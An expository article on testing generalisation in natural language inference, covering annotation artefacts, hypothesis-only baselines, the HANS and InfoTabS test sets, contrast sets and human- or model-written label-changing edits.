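# Contrast sets and unseen-domain test sets as tests of generalisation in natural language inference

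## What does natural language inference test, and what can a model learn instead?

In natural language inference (NLI), a computer system reads a premise, which it assumes is true, and decides how the premise bears on the truth of a second sentence, the hypothesis. Researchers have run shared competitions on the task since the mid-2000s, at first under the name "recognising textual entailment". They have valued it as a test of language understanding because it draws on word meaning, grammar, time, number and everyday knowledge.

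A model can score well on NLI without all of that. People write the examples, their writing habits correlate with the correct answers, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples can learn those correlations. Researchers have built two kinds of test set to detect this. A contrast set consists of a test example and slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer from the original. An unseen-domain test set covers topics that do not occur in the training data.

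### Premises, hypotheses and labels

Most NLI datasets have three labels, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) define in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, contradiction if the hypothesis must be false whenever the premise is true, and neutral otherwise.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example whose premise is a photograph's caption: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is an entailment, since one woman and two men make three. The hypothesis that she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family" is neutral, because the caption gives no motive. "A woman is not taking money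 for any of her sticks" is a contradiction, because she is selling them.

The labels depend partly on convention. The premise "A boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic" only if both describe the same sinking. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) discuss this case in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* and avoid most of the ambiguity by having both sentences describe one photograph.

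A premise can also be a table. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *INFOTABS*, took theirs from Wikipedia infoboxes, the summary panels that stand beside many articles. Here are some rows of one such table, about the album *Breakfast in America*, which Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, use as their example:

| Key | Value |
|---|---|
| Released | 29 March 1979 |
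| Recorded | May–December 1978 |
| Length | 46:06 |
| Genre | pop; art rock; soft rock |
| Producer | Peter Henderson, Supertramp |

In each row, the left-hand entry is the key and the right-hand entry is its value. The table entails that *Breakfast in America* is a 46-minute pop album, but a reader can confirm this only by combining the Genre and Length rows and recognising 46:06 as a running time. It contradicts the hypothesis that the album came out at the end of 1979. The hypothesis that most of the recording took place in the last month of 1978 is neutral because the sessions ran from May to December and no row shows how much was recorded in each month. No sentence in the table connects a key to its value or to the title, so the reader has to infer how they are related.

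### How the writers leave a trace

Large NLI datasets became possible when researchers paid crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, to write the hypotheses. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), Bowman and colleagues showed each worker a photo caption without the photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced some 570,000 pairs. Williams and colleagues used nearly the same method for MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs and takes its premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. The method is cheap and yields equal numbers of the three labels, and nobody has to search existing text for contradictions.

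It also leaves the worker to think up hundreds of false sentences quickly. Some methods are much easier than others, such as inserting a "not" or writing that the people in the picture are asleep, which rules out almost anything a caption might show them doing. Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artefacts. An artefact correlates with the label but doesn't determine it, since many true sentences contain "not" and some premises really are about sleeping people.

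"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" reports such patterns for every label. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI often use vague quantities like "some" and "at least", and general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", apparently because workers replaced a dog, a guitar or a beach with something broader. Neutral hypotheses add a plausible detail, so they contain adjectives ("tall", "sad"), superlatives ("first", "favorite") and clauses of cause or purpose. Contradictions contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", along with "sleeping" and "cat", the last probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

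The instructions given to SNLI's workers seem to have contributed to this. Their worked example used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". It gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence and one about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the possibly true one. The first contains two of the most common entailment cues, and the second contains the kind of purpose clause that marks neutral hypotheses.

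The strength of a cue is easy to measure. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, count how often a word *w* occurs in hypotheses with label *l* and divide by how often it occurs at all:

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

With three equally common labels, a word that carries no information about the label should appear with each one in about 0.33 of its occurrences. In SNLI, the share labelled contradiction was 0.88 for "sleeping" (108 occurrences) and 1.00 for "Nobody" (52), and the share labelled neutral was 0.93 for "tall" (44). In a dataset whose hypotheses were simplified from existing photo captions, and so were not written to fit a label, the highest shares were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7.

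A model can also use the length of a hypothesis to guess its label. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral, because adding a detail makes a sentence longer, while about half of those with five words or fewer were entailments. Some workers evidently wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

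### Why held-out accuracy does not expose the problem

The standard measure of a trained model is its held-out accuracy, which is its accuracy on examples collected in the same way as the training data but kept out of training. No caption in SNLI and no premise in MultiNLI appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets, so a model cannot do well by remembering a premise.

Separating the training and test sets doesn't remove the patterns created by the writers' habits. If 88% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" are contradictions in the whole collection, roughly the same share will be contradictions in any large random portion of it. A model that has learned "sleeping means contradiction" therefore benefits from the rule about as much on the test set as in training. A rule like this, which works on the dataset but is not the intended task, is called a shortcut. Held-out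 accuracy counts correct answers from inference and from shortcuts together.

Testing a model on new subject matter does not necessarily reveal whether it relies on cues instead of inference. MultiNLI has two test sets, a "matched" one from the five genres in the training data and a "mismatched" one from five other genres. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both under much the same instructions, and cues that a model learns from the first five genres work nearly as well on the others.

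### Predicting the label without the premise

The evidence for that comes from the hypothesis-only classifier, a model trained to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. If the label could be predicted only from the relation between the premise and the hypothesis, this classifier would do little better than always guessing the most frequent label, which gives about 35% accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI.

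Two groups published the test in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that looks only at which words and pairs of adjacent words occur. Poliak and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order, and applied it to ten datasets. Their accuracies, in per cent, nearly agree:

| | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
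| Most frequent label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Poliak and colleagues | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

(The MultiNLI figures in the last row are for the development sets.) A system could therefore label two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI correctly without seeing the premise. The classifier did better than always guessing the most frequent label on six of the ten datasets. Its largest gains relative to that baseline were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people were asked to write hypotheses.

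Some of what a hypothesis-only classifier learns is arguably legitimate knowledge about the world. On one of the ten datasets it reached 86.6%, above the best published result for systems that also saw the premise. Many hypotheses in that dataset had the form "X was sentient", and the classifier had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Such examples still do not test inference from a premise, but this is a different fault from a writer's habit of using the word "nobody", which lets the classifier predict the label from word choice.

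A second caution is that the existence of a shortcut does not prove that a model given both premise and hypothesis uses it. Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into an "easy" part, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. They then tested three strong models of the time on both parts. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MultiNLI, the same model scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. Reliance on artefacts would produce such a gap, but the gap is not conclusive evidence of it, since examples with obvious cues may also be simpler in other ways. The models were plainly using the premise too, since 72.7% is far above chance.

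Removing the easy examples would not solve the problem either. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and it would become a cue for those labels.

Hypothesis-only checks remain in routine use, and they keep finding artefacts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a simple word-based classifier that scored 54.3% on MultiNLI, in line with the 2018 figures. It scored only 42.0–43.1% on ANLI, whose writers were asked to fool strong models. Hypotheses written by language models also contain artefacts. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI's human-written sentences scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by OpenAI's GPT-4. The GPT-4 hypotheses contained similar cues to their labels, and those cues were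 more reliable.

A hypothesis-only score depends on the classifier, so a low score may mean that the classifier missed cues in the data. In *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of three Hebrew datasets, a classifier based on word frequencies reached 47.0% on one dataset, while a classifier with a stronger representation of the text reached 57.8% on the same items. The weaker classifier had missed many of the available cues. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, infers robustness to simple artefacts from hypothesis-only scores of 21–29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. Those scores come from general-purpose language models answering prompts. A model that has not trained on a dataset's labels has had no chance to learn its particular cues, so a trained classifier might still find some.

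### Word overlap and the HANS test set

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect shortcuts that use both the premise and the hypothesis. The best-known is word overlap, where a model predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails the same hypothesis.

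In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 examples in MultiNLI's training data that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. The 261 are weak evidence against the rule, since 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A model could handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first.

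The HANS test set checks whether models have adopted the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. It also covers two narrower versions of the rule. Under the first, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly entail "The actor danced". Under the second, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly entail "The artist slept". Each of the three versions has five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it fails. With 1,000 examples generated from each template, HANS has 30,000 in all. It uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral were hard to tell apart in many of these sentences.

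Four models were trained on MultiNLI and then tested on HANS. The strongest was BERT, a neural network first trained on a large body of general text and then fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of one task. BERT scored 84.1% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, all four models were almost always right when the correct answer was entailment, but when it was non-entailment their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT got every example wrong that only swapped the subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge").

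The sentences in HANS are somewhat peculiar, and crowd workers averaged 76% on them, well below the 92% that an earlier study found for the same population on MultiNLI. But the workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), whereas the models' errors were almost all on non-entailment. Difficulty alone would not produce that imbalance, but a habit of answering "entailment" whenever the words match would.

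BERT did not apply the rule blindly, since it recognised about half of the cases in which a clause after "if" or "unless" is not entailed. Its results also vary a great deal from one trained copy to the next. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) examined models with similar MultiNLI scores and found accuracies from 5% to 55% on the HANS word-overlap examples where the answer is non-entailment. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary fine-tuning averaged 84.6% on MultiNLI, with a spread of 0.2 points, and 9.5% on the same part of HANS, with a spread of 9.8. A single HANS score is therefore a poor guide to BERT in general. I think the variation is more telling than any single score, because models with similar held-out accuracy differed by as much as 50 points in how they handled word order.

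### InfoTabS and its three test sets

HANS targets shortcuts that its designers had guessed in advance, using sentences that no one would normally write. InfoTabS instead uses hypotheses that people wrote about real tables. It has an ordinary test set and two others that differ from the training data in a controlled way.

The dataset contains 2,540 Wikipedia infoboxes and 23,738 pairs of a table and a hypothesis. The tables in the training data are mostly about people, musicians, films, albums and cities. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues gave each table to three crowd workers, and each worker wrote one true sentence, one false sentence and one that might or might not be true, as in SNLI. Because they knew of SNLI's problems, they discouraged workers from restating a row or merely adding "not" or changing a number, and they paid a bonus for sentences that drew on several rows. These precautions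 had some effect. In the training data, hypotheses average 9.8 words for entailment and neutral and 9.4 for contradiction, so length predicts the label much less well than in SNLI. Other cues remain, and a hypothesis-only classifier still scores well above chance on the ordinary test set.

Training uses 1,740 of the tables, with 16,538 pairs. A development set, for use while building a model, and the three test sets have 200 tables and 1,800 pairs each:

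- α1 is an ordinary held-out set, with new tables from the same categories as the training data.
- α2 has hypotheses in which experts changed a few words to turn entailments into contradictions and contradictions into entailments, leaving the neutral ones alone.
- α3 has tables from domains that the training data lack, such as diseases and festivals.

The ordinary test set, α1, shares its writers with the training data because Gupta, Mehta and colleagues kept the mix of writers similar so that no one person would dominate a test set. About 40 people wrote some 90% of the dataset, and all 1,800 pairs in α1 come from workers who also wrote training examples. Any habits a model has learned from those workers will therefore help it again on α1. On α2 the same habits can mislead it, because an edit may reverse the label but leave the telltale phrasing in place. Cues specific to albums or films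 don't apply on α3, but the writers' general turns of phrase may carry over, since 1,647 of its 1,800 pairs come from people who also wrote for the training set. α2 and α3 remove the support of an artefact in different ways, but researchers use both to test whether a model still succeeds where the artefact no longer predicts the right label.

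## How is a test set built from small edits that change the label?

In 2020, the year InfoTabS appeared, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues published a general method for building contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They recommended that a dataset's creators write the contrast sets by hand, starting from the dataset's own test examples. They built such sets for ten existing datasets, on tasks from film-review sentiment to grammatical analysis.

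### Systematic gaps

The argument for contrast sets starts from a picture in which every possible example of a task is a point on a sheet of paper, coloured by its correct label. Only a complicated curve can follow the border between the colours. But the people who collect the data habitually avoid certain examples, which leaves parts of the sheet empty. Gardner and colleagues call these parts systematic gaps. A straight line may then separate the remaining points almost perfectly, because the points it would put on the wrong side lie in the gaps. A held-out test set has the same gaps, so the straight line does well there too.

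SNLI has a gap of this kind because "sleeping" is rare in its entailed hypotheses, even though a caption about a man asleep on a bench entails "A man is sleeping".

There are too many possible sentences to fill every gap in a dataset, and even experts can't list all the gaps. An editor can instead pick one test example (the "pivot") and add a few slightly edited versions of it. If the correct label changes among these versions but the model's prediction does not, the model will get some of them wrong.

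The formal definition follows the picture. A decision boundary usually means the surface between two labels. Sentences do not form a continuous space in which to draw a surface, so Gardner and colleagues use the term for the whole assignment of correct labels to inputs, which is a set of pairs (*x*, *y*). Given a distance function *d* and a small number ε, the local decision boundary around an example *x* is

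{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε}

A contrast set *C*(*x*) is any sample of inputs *x*′ that are less than a distance ε from an original example *x*, each paired with its correct label *y*′. Editors normally choose inputs for which *y*′ differs from *y*, the label of *x*. A model achieves contrast consistency on the set if it labels every member correctly.

The definition doesn't specify which distance to use or how to draw the sample. To check that its edits are small, *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) takes the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced and divides it by the length of the original. Changing "in" to "before" in an eight-word sentence gives a distance of 1/8, but so does changing "in" to "within", which may not change the meaning. A word count therefore cannot identify which edits change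 the label. Gardner and colleagues relied on experts to judge which inputs are similar and which edits to make.

A model that fails on a contrast set has the wrong decision boundary near the pivot, provided the labels are right. But no contrast set contains every input near its pivot, so a model that passes may still fail on an edit that the set leaves out.

### Rules for the editors

Gardner and colleagues give several rules for the work:

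- The authors of the dataset write the edits themselves. They know what the dataset is meant to test, and that is hard to explain to crowd workers.
- They first list the phenomena that the dataset covers, then edit along those lines. The edits should probe the original skills more thoroughly and should not add new kinds of difficulty.
- Each edit is small, so that any artefacts in the original stay in place while the label changes.
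- No model takes part. Editors who watch a model's answers drift towards the weaknesses of that one model. They may try a model on a handful of early edits to learn which phenomena deserve their time, but not while they write the set.
- The edits stay out of the training data, where a model could learn whatever patterns the editors left.

Ideally the contrast sets come out along with the dataset, before anyone has drawn conclusions from the ordinary test scores.

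One of the ten datasets asks whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. An original sentence described two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, face to face in one image. The editors changed the dogs to cats, "two" to "three", and "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored", and each change made the sentence false. In another edit, they kept the sentence and replaced a photograph.

For most of the datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand edits would take 17 to 50 hours. Grammatical analysis took about 15 minutes per example. This is little work compared with building a dataset, but experts have to do it. None of the ten datasets is a standard NLI dataset; the closest asks whether an argument supports or opposes a claim. The edited test sets for NLI come from other groups, most of which broke at least one of the rules.

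### Contrast sets and adversarial data

In the strict sense, an adversarial example is an input altered so that a model's answer changes while the correct label stays the same. Researchers often use "adversarial" more loosely, for any test set that models find difficult. If a model predicts entailment for "A man is sleeping" but not for "A man is asleep", given the same premise, the second sentence is an adversarial example in the strict sense. A contrast set instead tests whether the model's answer changes when a small edit changes the correct label. Gardner and colleagues describe the two methods as almost opposite.

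For Adversarial NLI, writers tried to fool strong models over repeated rounds, composing new hypotheses instead of making minimal edits to old ones. The dataset is therefore hard by design for the models of the time. Gardner and colleagues object that such data reflect the failures of the particular model used to collect them. A contrast set is not guaranteed to be difficult, and a model that has learned the task should do about as well on it as on the original test.

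Some editing systems search for small changes, but they aim to change a model's answer rather than the correct label. MiCE hides the words that most influence a model's answer and has a second model fill the blanks. It keeps the attempts that most raise the probability of a chosen different answer, and stops as soon as the first model gives that answer. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has a language model write an edit, tests it on the model under study, and has the edit revised with feedback until the prediction changes or the attempts run out. Both systems are meant to explain a model's behaviour.

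The success rates of such systems measure how often an edit changes a model's prediction, whether or not it changes the correct label. On SNLI hypotheses, three earlier methods changed a BERT model's prediction in 25–53% of cases, and the variants of iFlip did so in 54–83%. These figures exclude edits that turn an entailment into a contradiction but leave BERT's prediction the same, and they include edits that trigger one of BERT's shortcuts without changing the correct label. Because the rates depend on BERT as well as the editor, people need to label the edited examples again before using them as a contrast set.

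| Kind of data | Correct label | Part played by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast set | Usually changes | None |
| Adversarial example | Stays the same | Its answer must change |
| Adversarial NLI | New examples with any label | Writers try to make it fail |
| Edit that explains a prediction | May or may not change | Its answer must reach a chosen label |

Gupta and colleagues call α2 an adversarial test set because they expect its new sentences to confuse a model that has learned only superficial patterns. It isn't adversarial by the definitions above, because experts changed the correct labels and the recipe does not involve checking the edits against a model. In the same paper, they distinguish their approach from adversarial annotation and argue for test sets that differ from the training data along one chosen dimension.

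### How α2 was made

Experts swapped entailments and contradictions for α2 by changing as few words as possible in hypotheses that crowd workers had written in the ordinary way. They changed about 2.2 words per sentence on average, and no more than two in 72% of the hypotheses.

The paper's example starts from the hypothesis "Album X was released in the 21st century", which is an entailment if the date in the table's Released row is, say, 2005. Changing "in" to "before" makes it a contradiction. To tell the two apart, a reader has to find the row, take the year from the date, work out its century and check the result against the preposition. A model that relies only on the words "album", "released" and "century" has the same evidence in both cases, so it will give the same answer to both and get at least one wrong.

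The preposition doesn't reveal the label either. *Breakfast in America* came out in 1979, and for that table the version with "before" is the entailment and the version with "in" is the contradiction, so a model needs the table to tell which is which. Not every edit is this good. If an expert makes a sentence false by adding "never", a model can get the edited version right without looking at the table, because "never" is a familiar cue for contradiction.

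The experts chose not to edit neutral hypotheses, which are harder to relabel. Swapping entailment and contradiction often takes a single word, because the table already contains the fact that both depend on. A neutral hypothesis typically concerns something the table leaves out, so turning it into an entailment may mean replacing most of it. Because labels are almost equally frequent in InfoTabS, about a third of α2 consists of unedited neutral hypotheses, in which the writers' cues for "neutral" are as predictive as before. That helps to explain why a hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT scored 49.7% on α2, down from 63.5% on α1 but well above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

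α2 also differs from the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues in how its examples relate to the ordinary test. Its hypotheses resemble those of α1, but they belong to a separate set of tables. Gupta and colleagues report no scores on the unedited originals from which they made α2. A reader can compare a model's accuracy on α1 with its accuracy on α2, but not its answer to one sentence with its answer to the edited version, and so cannot work out contrast consistency. Some part of any difference between the two scores could come from the tables.

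There is good evidence that this part is small. Five crowd workers labelled every pair in the test sets, and their accuracy against the intended labels was 84.0% on α1 and 83.9% on α2, so the edits did not make the sentences harder or more ambiguous for people. But these figures also mean that roughly one label in six is open to dispute in either set.

### Revising SNLI by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected edited versions of SNLI examples in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, a year before the term "contrast set" came into use. They wanted the edited examples chiefly as training data, but the collection includes a test portion. The collection's design is more thorough than α2's because it covers both sentences and all three labels.

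Crowd workers edited 2,500 pairs from SNLI, with equal numbers of each label. In one task, they kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the two labels the pair did not have. In another, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise twice. They had to make the new label fit, keep the text coherent and avoid needless changes.

Many of the edits are as small as those in α2. For a premise about a woman crouching on a river bank and washing dishes, the hypothesis "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping" is neutral, and deleting "while camping" makes it an entailment. Other edits replace nearly everything after the subject. "Students are indoors" became "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts a premise set in a lecture hall but is hardly a minimal change. An edit to a premise can remove evidence for the hypothesis. The premise that a girl "has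 a tennis ball in her left pocket" entails a hypothesis about a ball in her pocket, but deleting "in her left pocket" makes the hypothesis neutral.

Three other workers checked each revised pair. If all three agreed, their judgement was final, and otherwise the authors decided. An original stayed in the collection only if all four of its revisions passed. This rule removed about 9% of the data. The test portion has 800 pairs with a revised premise and 800 with a revised hypothesis, made from 400 originals. Workers earned $0.65 for each revision, which took roughly four minutes, and $0.15 for each check.

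The two halves of the collection turned out to differ in a way that matters for anyone building such a set. Kaushik and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on the whole of SNLI, where it reached 69.0% on the ordinary test. With revised premises, the hypothesis is word for word the original one, and the classifier has to repeat its original answer. If that answer was right for the original pair, it is wrong for both revised pairs, since their labels are the other two. If it was wrong, it is right for exactly one of them. An accuracy of *a* on the originals should therefore become

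(1 − *a*) / 2

on the revised premises. For *a* = 69.0% that is 15.5%, and the measured figure was 15.4%. The artefacts are all still there, and they now mislead the classifier.

The same classifier scored 53.2% on the revised hypotheses. Every label in this half has changed too, so the score would again have been around 15% if the workers had kept the telltale words and added no others. They must have removed old cues and added new ones that suited the new label. For example, when they turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradicted one, "no" was among the words they inserted most often, and SNLI's original writers had favoured it too. People who write a false sentence quickly seem to use the same devices whether they start from scratch or edit someone else's sentence.

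Editing the premise avoids this problem for hypothesis-only shortcuts, though the edits could still add new cues to the premise. Edits to the hypothesis need a separate check, and a hypothesis-only classifier is an obvious choice.

### How often an edit should flip the label

Whether a batch of edits removes an artefact depends on how often the edits change the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) derive this relationship for tasks with two labels in *Competency Problems*. They assume that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding, so each label should accompany each word half the time.

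A simple case gives the idea. Suppose that a share *p* of the examples containing some word are positive, that the editors leave this word in place, and that they change the label in a share *s* of their edits regardless of what it was. Among the edited examples with that word, the positive share is then

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

If half the edits change the label, *s* is one half and *p*′ is one half whatever *p* was, so the word is no longer a cue. If every edit changes the label, *s* is 1 and *p*′ is 1 − *p*. A word that appeared with the positive label 90% of the time now appears with it 10% of the time, so the artefact is as strong as before but predicts the opposite label.

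*Competency Problems* proves a more general result in which editors may also add and remove words. It finds three ways to get data free of single-word cues: start from data that has none, have the edits add every absent word and remove every present one, or change the label half of the time for each word. Only the third is practical. The proof assumes that the words, the edits and the label changes are independent, which no human editor achieves. The paper therefore offers the result as guidance and advises dataset builders to keep measuring cues as the edits come in.

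They tested the idea on two of the contrast sets from 2020. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a paragraph, for a typical word, 43% of the edits involving it changed the label. Many words in the original questions predicted the answer, but almost none in the edited questions did. In the IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews contained about as many words that predicted the label as the originals.

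Flipping every label is still reasonable if a test counts originals and edits together. The shares *p* and 1 − *p* then average to one half, so a word that the editors left unchanged is useless as a cue across the whole set. The problem arises when the test contains only the edits, as α2 does. All the entailment and contradiction labels in α2 have been swapped, so a model that follows an unchanged cue will do worse than guessing on those examples, whereas on a balanced set it would merely gain nothing from the cue.

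### Edits by grammatical rule

Expert editing is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. In *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2020) used a hand-built computer grammar of English. Their program parses a sentence into a representation of its structure and meaning, changes one feature, such as the tense, and uses the grammar to generate every sentence that fits the result. GPT-2, an early language model, then picks the most natural-sounding one. The program can turn a sentence into a question, a passive or a negation, change its tense, add "may", swap subject and object, or recast "Alice saw Bob" as "It is Alice who saw Bob". It can also combine these changes.

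The program does not determine how an edit affects the label, so Li and colleagues added rules for the transformations used in their NLI experiments. Putting both sentences into the passive does not change the label. Adding "may" to the premise changes entailment or contradiction to neutral. For example, "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", but "Alice may be driving a car" does not. The label also becomes neutral when one sentence is put in the past and the other in the future, on the reasoning that events at different times are seldom related.

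The transformation rules sometimes assign the wrong label. For example, "Alice died" contradicts "Alice will be eating", even though the rule implies otherwise. When three experts labelled 100 transformed pairs, they agreed with the rules on 92% of the pairs whose label was meant to stay the same and 76% of those whose label was meant to change. Since about a quarter of the label changes are in doubt, a low score on these examples can't be attributed to the model alone.

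The method has two other weaknesses. First, the program transformed only 21.0% of the pairs in MultiNLI and 19.7% of those in SNLI, and the grammar is more likely to fail on complicated sentences, so the results lean towards simple ones. Second, every changed label becomes neutral, because the new label is neutral whenever "may" is added to a premise or the tenses don't match. A model that has seen a few such pairs could learn "may means neutral", a shortcut as crude as "sleeping means contradiction". Li and colleagues concede that models trained on their examples may have memorised this shortcut.

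### Edits written by language models

Gardner and colleagues doubted in 2020 that a program could make label-changing edits, because one that did so reliably would have to locate the boundary between labels and could in most cases already do the task. Within two years, language models could make such edits about as well as crowd workers. In *DISCO*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) blanked out one phrase at a time in an SNLI premise and had OpenAI's GPT-3 fill the blank so that the hypothesis became true, false or merely possible. They generated far more edits than they needed and filtered them twice. They first used simple rules to remove edits that copied the instructions, repeated too much of the hypothesis or relied on negation words. They then used a second model, already trained on NLI, and kept the edits that raised its probability for the intended label.

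Crowd workers who saw only the new pairs labelled a sample of 510, along with human-written edits from the collection of Kaushik and colleagues. The table gives the percentage for which their majority label was the intended one:

| Change of label | Human-written edits | GPT-3 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment to contradiction | 86.4 | 78.5 |
| Neutral to contradiction | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Entailment to neutral | 82.4 | 82.7 |
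| Contradiction to neutral | 73.4 | 75.8 |
| Neutral to entailment | 84.3 | 85.5 |
| Contradiction to entailment | 82.3 | 92.4 |
| Reported average | 82.6 | 83.1 |

The averages are too close to rank the two sources. GPT-3 did worse only at contradictions, where it tended to write neutral sentences instead. Chen and colleagues suggest that people do better there partly because they use tricks such as negation, which make the contradiction certain but leave a strong artefact.

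The column for human-written edits shows that a new panel disagreed with more than one in six of them, even though three workers had already checked them. Some of this disagreement is normal for NLI labels, but it still limits what readers can conclude from a gap of a few points on edited data.

The automatic filter would also be a poor way to make a test set, because it discards correct edits that the filtering model mislabels. The remaining edits are biased towards cases that the model already labels correctly. For their test pairs, Chen and colleagues had three people label each pair and used those labels.

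Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, used far less human labour. He took 500 SNLI test examples of each label and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite each hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. This produced 3,000 edits, covering all six label changes, in 90 minutes. For contradictions, he told the model to make as few changes as necessary and to make the contradiction obvious and unambiguous. Lin reviewed a random 10% of the edits by hand, judged their quality consistently high and did no further checking.

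That is weak support for the labels. A small model fine-tuned on SNLI scored 89.0% on the ordinary test and 83.2% on the edits. Lin attributes the gap to reliance on artefacts, but if even a modest share of the intended labels were wrong, they could account for much of it. The demand for obvious contradictions may instead have narrowed the gap by encouraging blunt negations, which models recognise most easily. Lin also did not sort the edits by linguistic phenomenon, so the errors can be broken down by label change but not by whether they involve, for example, number or tense.

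*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can check the labels of edited examples. Five models wrote the edits, and 15 judge models and 90 human participants assessed how often an edit had changed the correct label. Even the best judge's estimate differed from the participants' by 22.8 percentage points on average. For SNLI, the participants found a new label in every edit they saw, while the judges' estimates were 14 to 62 points lower. The judges closest to the participants were unrelated to the model that wrote the edits and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. Models fine-tuned on it were generally the most accurate on its ordinary examples but were among the least reliable judges of the edits.

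## How should scores on these sets be compared with held-out accuracy?

The most common comparison is the drop, which is a model's held-out accuracy minus its accuracy on the edited or unseen-domain set. Gardner and colleagues measured it on all ten of their datasets. For each one they took a model at or near the best of its time, trained it on the ordinary training data, and tested it on both the original test and the edited examples. Every model did worse on the edits, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Five of the results are:

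| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Drop | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 (is a sentence true of two photographs?) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM (does an argument support a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 78.8 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0 |
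| Dependency parsing (which word does a phrase belong to?) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 18.7 | 17.3 |

The first two DROP figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit to an answer that shares words with the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without the chance level. On a yes/no task with equally common answers, guessing gives 50%, so the NLVR2 model's lead over guessing fell by more than half, from 26.4 points to 11.1. The IMDb model lost about a fifth of its lead. DROP's answers are free text, so guessing would score close to zero. Gardner and colleagues warn against comparing the drops across datasets.

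The drop also depends on which examples the "original" score covers. Ideally, it would cover exactly the examples that the editors changed. For DROP, however, the original score of 79.9 matches what *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019) reports for the same model on the whole hidden test set. The original score for Quoref, another of the ten datasets, likewise matches the full-test figure in *Quoref* (2019). If the editors tended to pick harder examples than average, part of these drops comes from their choice of examples rather than their edits.

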